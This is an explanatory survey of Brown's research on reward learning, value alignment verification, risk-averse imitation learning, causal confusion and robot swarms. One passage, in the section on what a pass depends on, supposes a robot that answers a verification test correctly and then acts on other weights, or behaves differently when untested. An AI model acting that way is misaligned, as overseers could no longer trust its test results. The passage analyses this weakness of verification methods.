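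Passing the test shows alignment only in the environment it was designed for. If the courier later finds a shortcut that gains 2.5 units of speed for one unit of damage, the owner would want the robot to take it (2.5 − 2 = 0.5), but the robot with weights (1, −3) would refuse (2.5 − 3 = −0.5). Brown and colleagues proved that a tester who can build any environment can avoid this problem. In each state of these test environments, the robot chooses between staying and gambling on a move to either the best or the worst state. Suppose the owner scores a state at 0.6, on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best, and allows an error of 0.05. The robot should stay when the gamble has a 55% chance of ending in the best state, and gamble when the chance is 65%. Two such environments are enough to verify approximate alignment in every environment with the same states and rewards. However,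 a single query here means the robot's complete policy in one environment, so the "two-query test" involves a choice in nearly every state.

### Exact tests and heuristics

When the robot reveals only its actions, the guarantee no longer holds. For this case, Brown and colleagues proposed three heuristics for choosing the states in which to ask the robot what it would do. They compared these heuristics with the exact tests in random grid worlds, using robots they had built to be misaligned.

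| Test | What the robot reveals | Exact guarantee? | Result with misaligned robots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward weights | Its weights, in one answer | Yes | Caught all of them |
| Preferences | Choices between two behaviours | Yes, if the questions cover the inequalities | Caught all of them |
| Machine teaching | Actions along informative routes | No | Caught nearly all |
| Non-redundant inequalities | Actions in a few states | No | Fewer questions, more wrong passes |
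| Critical states | Actions wherever a typical action would be costly | No | Many questions, and more as the grid grew |

Every robot in this comparison was misaligned, so the results show how often a test passes a misaligned robot but not how often it fails an aligned one. The exact tests can be very short. In one grid, where the reward was 50 for the goal, −1 for an ordinary cell and −50 for water, two preference questions were enough. The first was whether the robot would rather reach the goal than cross more ordinary cells, and the second was whether it would rather cross ordinary cells than water.

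For people who can't write down their reward weights, Brown and colleagues had a program ask for preferences between pairs of options in simulated driving, then built the test from the answers. They left out questions where the two options seemed almost equally good, because a robot that is good enough might get those wrong. With a simulated person, the best tests classified every candidate reward function correctly, and one of them used only six of the 100 questions the person answered. Collecting more than 50 answers improved accuracy very little.

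The evidence that the method works with real human preferences is thin. Its best accuracy with them was 72%, compared with about 50% for guessing, since the team had aimed for an even mix of aligned and misaligned candidates. The authors supplied the preferences themselves. They also decided which candidates were aligned, by looking at the best drive under each one and judging whether it seemed reasonable. They called this labelling "unjustified", though good enough for a pilot.

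### What a pass depends on

Brown and colleagues consider the shared features their biggest assumption. They argue that the features can be very complex, that other researchers have built robots that detect when a feature is missing, and that an approximate match can still make a useful test. These arguments are reasonable, but they don't cover a feature the tester never thought of. If the courier also gives weight to noise, and the two options in every question are equally noisy, it can pass whatever that weight is.

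The test assumes that the robot is rational, which connects its answers to its behaviour. A robot with the right weights but a badly trained policy would pass a test of its weights and still drive badly. Brown and colleagues left relaxing this assumption to future work.

The proofs also assume that the robot's answers match the weights it acts on. That is harmless for a program whose weights an engineer can read, but a robot that knew its owner's preferences could give the right answers and then act on other weights. A rational robot would have a reason to do this if passing gave it more chances to collect its own reward. Asking for actions instead of preferences helps only if the robot acts the same way when nobody is testing it. A developer can also train a robot to pass a fixed test.

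*Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024), a dissertation on mobile robots, credits Brown and colleagues with formally introducing the verification problem but uses other methods to check its robots. Open Philanthropy later gave Brown a grant for value alignment research.

### Hedging between reward functions

In Austin, Brown could measure the value at risk of a finished policy, but finding the policy with the best value at risk is computationally intractable in general. Value at risk also ignores how bad the outcomes beyond the cut-off are. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, replaced it with *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average outcome in the worst cases. Their method, BROIL, which Brown developed while still at Austin, finds the policy that maximizes

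$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\psi(\pi,R)] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[\psi(\pi,R)]$$

Here *R* is a reward function drawn from the posterior distribution, and $\psi(\pi,R)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under *R*. With $\alpha$ at 0.95, the second term is the average return under the worst 5% of reward functions. The user chooses $\lambda$, from 1 (only the average matters) to 0 (only the worst cases matter).

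Suppose one policy earns 10 under 95% of the reward functions and −50 under the rest, while another always earns 5. The first has the higher average, 7 against 5, but a CVaR of −50. It scores higher overall only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.965.

CVaR has a convenient mathematical form:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X] = \max_\sigma\Big(\sigma - \tfrac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}[\max(0,\sigma - X)]\Big)$$

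This makes the problem a linear program when there are finitely many states and actions and the effect of each action on the state is known. A laptop could solve problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds.

Brown and colleagues tried it on a factory machine that ages through four stages. Replacing parts is expensive. Doing nothing is usually cheap but carries a small risk of a very high cost, and that risk grows as the machine ages. With $\lambda$ at 1, the policy never replaced anything. With $\lambda$ at 0, it sometimes replaced parts in the second and third stages and always did so in the fourth. Values of $\lambda$ in between lowered the average return slightly and greatly improved the worst cases.

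In a grid world, BROIL's most cautious setting sent the robot through a red cell, although the demonstrator had avoided red, because the white cells on the longer route might carry a penalty too. The cautious robot avoided red when its returns were measured relative to the demonstrator's. Brown and colleagues warn that BROIL does not guarantee safety and may not match people's intuitions about safe behaviour.

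*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to continuous movement and unknown physics. Its algorithm, PG-BROIL, records the current policy's behavior and scores it under every sampled reward function. It then adjusts the policy, giving extra weight to the reward functions under which the policy does worst. This takes more computation than ordinary training but no more practice in the environment.

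In the simulated TrashBot task, a robot had to collect trash while staying out of a grey border region. It learned from just three pairwise preferences. Using PG-BROIL, the robot collected an average of 8.4 pieces per episode and spent 0.1 steps in the grey region. The best of five other methods collected an average of 3.4 pieces, and all five spent at least 1.2 steps in the region.

The preferences left it unclear whether the person cared about trash or about being in the white region, because the two went together in the demonstrations. One competing method learned a small reward for being in the white region and apparently stayed there. Optimizing the average reward function from Bayesian REX also did badly, with 1.6 pieces, because that function rewarded being in the white region about as much as collecting trash. PG-BROIL's posterior contained many reward functions that penalized being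 in the white region, so it treated staying there as risky.

The 8.4 is for $\lambda$ = 0.8, the best of the settings tried, but a robot that doesn't know the true reward couldn't tell which setting was best. Javed and colleagues had also reduced the problem to three hand-picked features. Training sometimes became unstable when $\lambda$ was close to 0. In one navigation task, the policy for $\lambda$ = 0 did worse than the one for 0.2 both on average and in the worst cases, even though it was supposed to optimize only the worst cases.

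### Rewards that predict preferences but teach the wrong behaviour

TrashBot was a small example of *causal confusion*, in which a learner mistakes something that accompanies good behaviour for what makes it good. Tien, He and colleagues, including Brown and Dragan, studied it systematically in *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). They used three simulated robot arms: one reaches for a point, one feeds a person with a spoon, and one scratches a person's itch.

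As in D-REX, they added random actions to a trained policy to get recordings of varying quality. They compared every pair of 120 recordings using the true reward function, which gave 7,140 preferences without labelling errors. They trained a neural network on these preferences to learn a reward function, then trained a policy on the learned reward for a million steps. They repeated the experiment with 52,326 preferences.

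| Task | Held-out preferences predicted (7,140) | Success, learned reward (7,140) | Success, learned reward (52,326) | Success, true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching | 96% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Feeding | 96% | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Scratching | 92% | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.97 |

The fault lay in the learned rewards, since training did find behaviour that they rated highly. In the feeding task, the learned reward function scored the poor policy at 106 and the good one at 69, while their true scores were −45 and 129.

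The reaching arm shows how this happens. In the recordings, speed correlated slightly with reward, so the network gave it a small positive weight. That hardly affected its predictions about the recordings. But during training the policy could spin the arm far faster than in any recording, and at those speeds the small weight outweighed everything else, so the arm learned to spin instead of reaching. Held-out preferences can't reveal this error because they come from the same recordings.

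Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions and found several causes:

- *Irrelevant features.* Removing inputs that had no bearing on the true reward generally helped. It didn't help in feeding, where the network had misread a relevant input, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. It rewarded movement in one direction without limit, so the arm pushed into and past the person's head.
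- *Errors in the preferences.* Under one model of human error, fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong, yet performance fell sharply while accuracy on test preferences stayed high.
- *Missing information.* When the network couldn't see where the food was, feeding success fell from 0.97 to 0.04. The arm brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. An agent with the same limited view and the true reward succeeded 99% of the time.
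- *Relevant features that need combining.* Scratching depends on contact, force and movement since the last contact. The network had all of these but never learned the combination. Adding a ready-made "scratched" signal improved performance greatly.

A larger network did not reliably help. Nor did a penalty for straying from the states in the recordings, which made performance worse.

The study shows that the failure can be severe, but not how common it is, because the team chose to present tasks that showed the problem. On HalfCheetah, the running robot from the T-REX experiments, the learned reward was roughly right with the two larger datasets, probably because the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. But even with the most data, a policy trained on the learned reward succeeded only 33% of the time, compared with 86% for one trained on the true reward. The robot had roughly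 the right values but a poor policy, which is the case that the rationality assumption in *Value Alignment Verification* excludes. The preferences were also simulated and fixed in advance. Collecting new ones as the policy changes might catch some of these errors, but Tien and colleagues explored that only briefly.

### Asking for help without wearing out the supervisor

In DAgger, an established method of imitation learning, a person keeps supplying the correct actions while the robot practises, which takes up their attention. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), which Brown wrote with Ryan Hoque, Goldberg and others, has the robot ask for help only in states that are novel (unlike its training data) or risky (where it is likely to fail). Novelty alone is not enough because a robot can also need help in a familiar state if the task is delicate there.

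Every request also makes the supervisor switch tasks. To reduce this switching, Brown and his coauthors added hysteresis to the controller, so the robot uses one condition for calling the supervisor and a different one for taking back control. Without that gap, a robot near the threshold could hand control back and forth repeatedly.

With ThriftyDAgger, human interventions fell by 21%, the supervisor's performance on side tasks rose by 57%, and the robots' throughput rose by 80%. These are relative figures, so they don't show how often the supervisor still had to step in. The results are relevant to Brown's earlier question of how many robots one person can manage. In the fan-out formula from his swarm research, less frequent requests for help mean a longer neglect time and so a higher fan-out.

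## The lab at the University of Utah, 2022 to 2026

At Utah, Brown leads the Aligned, Robust, and Interactive Autonomy (ARIA) Lab. The lab lists its research areas as reward learning, assistive and medical robotics, safety and robustness, and multi-agent systems, the last of which returns to his earlier work on swarms. Brown's curriculum vitae lists him as an assistant professor, and papers from July and November 2026 still carry his Utah address.

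Brown taught a course called Human-AI Alignment in autumn 2022 and autumn 2023. Between the two, Open Philanthropy gave $31,773 to develop the course (*University of Utah — Course on Human-AI Alignment*, 2023). A separate $140,000 from Open Philanthropy supports research on verifying how far an AI system is aligned with human values, the problem that his driving test for robots addresses.

Larger sums came from the US government. According to Brown, the National Science Foundation awarded him $439,425 for 2024 to 2027 to work on high-confidence guarantees for learned rewards and policies. Over the same years, he has a $765,762 share of an $11.9 million surgical robotics project funded by ARPA-H, a federal health research agency. The Army Research Laboratory supports his work on human-machine teams, and his share of one grant is $300,000.

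### When has a robot seen enough?

In Austin, Brown had a robot stop asking questions once its value at risk fell below a threshold. The threshold was in units of reward, which mean little to the person who has to choose it. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) turned the idea into a general stopping rule with a scale that is easier to interpret. It was a finalist for best paper at the 2024 Human-Robot Interaction conference.

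They measured a policy's regret as a share of the gap between the best policy and one that acts at random:

$$\text{regret}(\pi, R) = \frac{V_R^{*} - V_R^{\pi}}{V_R^{*} - V_R^{\text{rand}}}$$

A regret of 0 means the policy is as good as possible, and 1 means it is no better than random. If the best policy earns 10, a random one earns 2 and the robot's policy earns 8, the regret is (10 − 8)/(10 − 2), or 0.25.

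The user picks a regret limit $\epsilon$ and a confidence level $\alpha$. The robot has enough demonstrations *D* when

$$P\big(\text{regret}(\pi_{\text{robot}}, R^*) \le \epsilon \mid D\big) \ge \alpha$$

where $R^*$ is the person's true reward function. The robot can't see $R^*$, so it uses its posterior distribution instead. After each new demonstration it goes through four steps:

1. It updates the posterior by Bayesian IRL and draws a sample of reward functions.
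2. It finds the most probable reward function and the best policy for it.
3. It works out that policy's regret under every sampled reward function and sorts the results.
4. It reads off the value at risk, moving up the list to allow for the limited sample, as in the Austin work. If the figure is at or below $\epsilon$, the robot stops. Otherwise it asks for another demonstration.

With 100 samples, $\alpha$ at 0.95 and $\epsilon$ at 0.3, the robot stops asking only if the 99th smallest regret is 0.3 or less. It keeps asking if the policy's regret exceeds 0.3 under two or more of the sampled reward functions.

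Trinh and colleagues compared this with two rules adapted from ordinary machine learning. The convergence rule stops when the policy stays the same for several demonstrations in a row, but that can happen just because the teacher keeps showing the same thing. The validation rule sets some demonstrations aside and stops when the policy reproduces them all, which uses up examples the robot could have learned from.

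In simulated grids and driving, the value-at-risk rule almost always stopped at the right time, and it needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than validation. Validation was about as accurate overall, so the new rule's advantage over it is that it saves the teacher time. Convergence was much less accurate. Older theoretical bounds would have been impractical here, since the better of two required 180,451 demonstrations for a regret limit of 0.3 in the grids.

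The user study had 11 participants from the university campus. Each taught a simulated robot six times, using each rule once in a grid world and once in a driving task, without knowing which rule was running. They taught a given reward function in the grid world and made up their own for driving. The regret limit was 0.3. Afterwards, they watched the learned policy and rated how well it matched their intent from 1 to 5.

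| Task | Measure | Value at risk | Convergence | Validation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid world | Share of states demonstrated | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Grid world | User rating | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Driving | Share of states demonstrated | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Driving | User rating | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The savings in demonstrations were statistically significant in both tasks, but the differences in ratings were not, which is unsurprising with 11 people. The rule still worked even though participants made mistakes in 14% of their grid demonstrations and 8% of their driving ones. It also needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than in the simulations, probably because people choose informative examples, while the simulated teacher picked states at random.

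A regret limit of 0.3 is loose. It lets the robot's performance fall almost a third of the way from perfect to random, which would be alarming in a real car. A stricter limit requires more demonstrations. The method is also slow, because after every demonstration the computer has to draw a new sample of reward functions from the posterior and find the best policy for each one. The user study covered only two small worlds with a finite number of states, though the simulations also included two continuous tasks, landing a spacecraft and steering a robot around lava.

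*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) showed that even unlimited feedback in a single environment can leave the reward function ambiguous. For example, a robot taught only in a building without stairs can't learn how much its owner dislikes it using stairs. The paper's algorithm therefore picks a set of environments that rule out different reward functions, then picks feedback within each that is informative and takes little effort to give. In environments held back for testing, the resulting policies had substantially lower regret than policies taught with the same amount of feedback spread evenly.

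Larian and colleagues also compared how well different kinds of feedback narrow the possible rewards. With five pieces of each, demonstrations did best, because one demonstration implies that many alternatives are worse. With unlimited feedback, pairwise preferences did best, because they can compare any two behaviours, including two bad ones. Emergency stops were the least informative in both cases.

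### Other checks on learned behaviour

In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2023), Akansha Kalra and Brown learned reward functions as decision trees, which a person can read. The trees could expose a reward that relied on the wrong features even when the resulting behaviour looked fine, and this check did not require training a policy first.

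Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025) trained several networks on the same surgical task and used disagreement among the networks as an early warning that the robot should call a human (*Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*). On a physical da Vinci research robot, their system performed 47.5% better than the previous best learned method, with no extra training after simulation.

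A third project was on *behaviour cloning*, which trains a policy to copy demonstrated actions without using a reward function. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) reports that small, deliberate changes to the pixels of a camera image badly disrupt most current methods, and that a change designed against one method often works against others.

### Which swarm behaviours survive contact with real robots?

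Brown's 2016 search for swarm behaviours relied on five measurements that he and his colleagues had devised by hand for one kind of robot. He and his doctoral student Connor Mattson later tried to have a neural network learn the measurements instead. In *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors*, Mattson and Brown (2023) turned the last part of each simulation into a small greyscale picture of the robots' paths and trained the network to reduce each picture to five numbers.

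Training had two stages. In the first, nobody labelled anything. The program took a picture *a*, made a cropped and rotated copy *p*, and picked another picture *n* at random. The network learned to put the copy closer than the stranger by minimizing

$$\max\{\lVert a-p\rVert - \lVert a-n\rVert + m,\ 0\}$$

where *a*, *p* and *n* now stand for the network's five-number outputs and *m* is a margin. In the second stage, a person sorted a small fraction of the pictures into known behaviours or declared a new one. Each label gave many further comparisons, because any two pictures in one class should sit closer together than either does to a picture from another class. Novelty search then worked as before, with a filter to skip controllers that were likely to be dull, such as those that barely moved.

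Mattson and Brown tested the five numbers on labelled examples, checking how often two pictures of the same behaviour came out closer together than two of different behaviours. For the one-sensor robot from 2016, the hand-made measurements were right 84.7% of the time, the network after its first stage 86.5%, and the full method 88.1%. For a new robot with two sensors, the figures were 67.5%, 72.1% and 74.3%. Most of the improvement came before any human feedback, and the rest came from the last step, which combines the person's labels with the filter.

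With two sensors, the search returned 6.1 distinct behaviours on average, compared with 5.1 for the old measurements, counting "random" as a behaviour. The team reported two new behaviours. In a *nested cycle*, one ring of robots circles inside another. In a *concave path*, the robots follow each other round a loop with dents in it. The new method never found the concave path, but random sampling and searches with the old measurements did.

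All of this work took place in a frictionless simulator. Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning*, moved the search to eight small wheeled robots, mostly 3D-printed and costing about $80 each. They adjusted both the robots and the simulator so that the two matched more closely. The original infrared sensor missed half of the robots at 25 centimetres, so they fitted a laser sensor. Colliding robots jammed each other's wheels, so they added bump shields. They added friction to the simulator, and they limited the robots to 9 centimetres a second, less than half their top speed, to give the sensors time to react.

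They also trained the network on unlabelled videos alone. Searches with this network found an average of 2.6 behaviours, compared with 2.0 for the 2023 training method and 1.6 for the hand-made measurements.

Searches with the learned and the hand-made measurements found a total of 30 controllers that produced a recognizable collective behaviour. On the real robots, 20 of them worked at the first attempt and 27 within three. The paper gives the first-attempt success rate as 70%, which would be 21 controllers. Of the 18 controllers from the unadjusted simulator, only 4 worked at the first attempt and 5 within three.

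Aggregation, cyclic pursuit and dispersal transferred to the real robots. Wall following and milling, both from the 2016 list, never worked on the hardware, and the adjusted simulator did not produce them either. Real walls have friction, so the robots couldn't slide along them. Milling involves many head-on collisions, and real robots can't slip past each other. Milling had been the most striking find in 2016, but for these robots at least, it was a product of the simulator. The tests used only eight robots in an arena under two metres wide, so they don't show whether other hardware could mill.

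### Teaching a team one robot at a time

To get a swarm to do a particular job, a person could demonstrate it, but nobody can steer several robots well at once. Brown started from the same difficulty at BYU. In *R2BC* (Round-Robin Behavior Cloning), Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025) let the person drive one robot while the others run the policies they have learned so far. The researchers presented it at the 2026 International Conference on Robotics and Automation.

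The person demonstrates the task with the first robot, then the second, and so on round the team. The program stores what robot *i* observed, $o_i$, and what the person made it do, $a_i$. At regular intervals it retrains each robot on its own examples by minimizing

$$L(\theta_i) = \sum_{(o_i,a_i)} \lVert \pi_{\theta_i}(o_i) - a_i \rVert^2$$

where $\theta_i$ are the parameters of that robot's policy. Early on, the other robots blunder about. That turns out to be useful, because the person has to show how to recover from a teammate's mistakes.

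In four simulated tasks with two or three robots, R2BC matched or beat ordinary behaviour cloning trained on demonstrations of the whole team acting together. A trained program produced those demonstrations, which were near-perfect and so contained few mistakes to learn from. R2BC's results became unreliable when the researchers stopped the teammates from learning between demonstrations.

They then tested three physical robots on two tasks: driving to separate goals and pushing a long block together. The researchers gave the demonstrations themselves, in simulation. For the comparison method, one person had to control all three robots with two gamepads, sometimes laid flat on a table. During the physical runs, a supervisor could step in zero, one or two times, for three seconds each, to free a stuck robot.

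| Task | Interventions allowed | R2BC's score relative to joint control | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Navigation | 0 | 3.25 times | 0.077 |
| Navigation | 1 | 3.92 times | 0.009 |
| Navigation | 2 | 3.36 times | below 0.005 |
| Block pushing | 0 | 5.9 times | 0.013 |
| Block pushing | 1 | 5.84 times | 0.011 |
| Block pushing | 2 | 3.16 times | 0.024 |

The ratios are large, but each is based on five starting positions. The tests were one-tailed, which makes significance easier to reach, yet navigation without help still missed the usual 0.05 cut-off. The people teaching the robots also knew the method well. Mattson and colleagues plan studies with non-experts, but I expect scale to be the harder problem.

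 Every robot needs its own demonstrations, so the teacher's work grows with the team, whereas one operator at BYU could steer flocks of 100.

Behaviour cloning also limits a team to roughly the skill of its teacher. In *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Mattson and Brown (2026) used R2BC as a starting point for learning by trial and error. During training, each robot has two policies, one cloned from the person and one still learning, and each proposes an action. The method uses networks that estimate future reward to score every combination of proposals across the team, eight for three robots, and favours the best. It also pulls the learning policy towards the cloned one wherever the cloned action still scores higher. After training, each robot runs its learned policy alone.

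The method beat the cloned policies in all four simulated tasks and the demonstrator in two. In one of those two, three robots lift a package balanced on a beam. The demonstrator, a trained program, succeeded 37% of the time, the cloned policies 29% and the new method 42%. In a package-pushing task, the method stayed well below the demonstrator. With human demonstrations of a third task, it overtook the cloned policies after about 123,000 steps of practice, while the two best alternatives needed nearly 300,000 to do so.

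Zhang and colleagues ran everything in simulation, and the human data came from one author on one task. The method also needs a known reward function, which Brown's other work treats as missing. Zhang and colleagues suggest learning the reward from human preferences. That would bring back the risk of causal confusion, since the robot arm at Berkeley found the flaws in its learned reward through trial and error.

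### Brown's views on alignment

In *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems*, a talk for new faculty at the AAAI conference on AI, Brown (2025) described getting AI systems to do what people actually want as one of the biggest open challenges in alignment and safety. Even experts, he argued, find it hard to write down a reward function for things like good driving or how you like your bed made. Demonstrations and preferences are easier to give, but they are noisy and ambiguous, so a system that learns from them should track its uncertainty about what the person meant, act cautiously where that uncertainty matters, and ask the person questions.

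Brown credits the underlying idea to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Russell proposes that designers stop giving machines fixed objectives and have them pursue people's objectives, which the machines must learn and can never be sure of. A robot can learn from a correction only if it is uncertain about its reward function, because it can then treat the correction as evidence about what it should be doing.

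Brown emphasizes robustness. He argues that many tasks require human input because the goal is to do what a particular person wants. Only the owner, for example, can say whether a robot has put the groceries in the right place. For such tasks, he considers it a mistake to make a system robust by shielding it from human input or removing the need for that input, as engineers often do. Cars and service robots also have to predict what people will do, and they can't learn that without data from people.

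One objection is that uncertainty protects people only if something close to their true reward function is among the candidates. Brown's driving test relied on the same assumption about shared features. Without it, more demonstrations may only make the robot more confident in a reward function that leaves something out. Trinh and colleagues concede that the assumption is strong, but reply that it is common in the field and that researchers are getting better at matching a robot's features to a person's. Better matching makes the problem rarer, but a robot still can't tell from its posterior when all the candidates are wrong.

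People also disagree with each other. Brown has suggested that BROIL, his method for hedging between reward functions, could hedge between the values of different people or groups. The same mathematics applies, with each person's reward function replacing a guess about one person's. But somebody would have to choose $\lambda$, which would determine how much the worst-off count relative to the average.

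Brown's statements on alignment are about this technical problem. His CV lists invited talks from 2014 to 2025, including one at an OpenAI alignment workshop in 2023. None of the titles mentions regulation or when highly capable AI might arrive, and the AAAI abstract contains no position on either.
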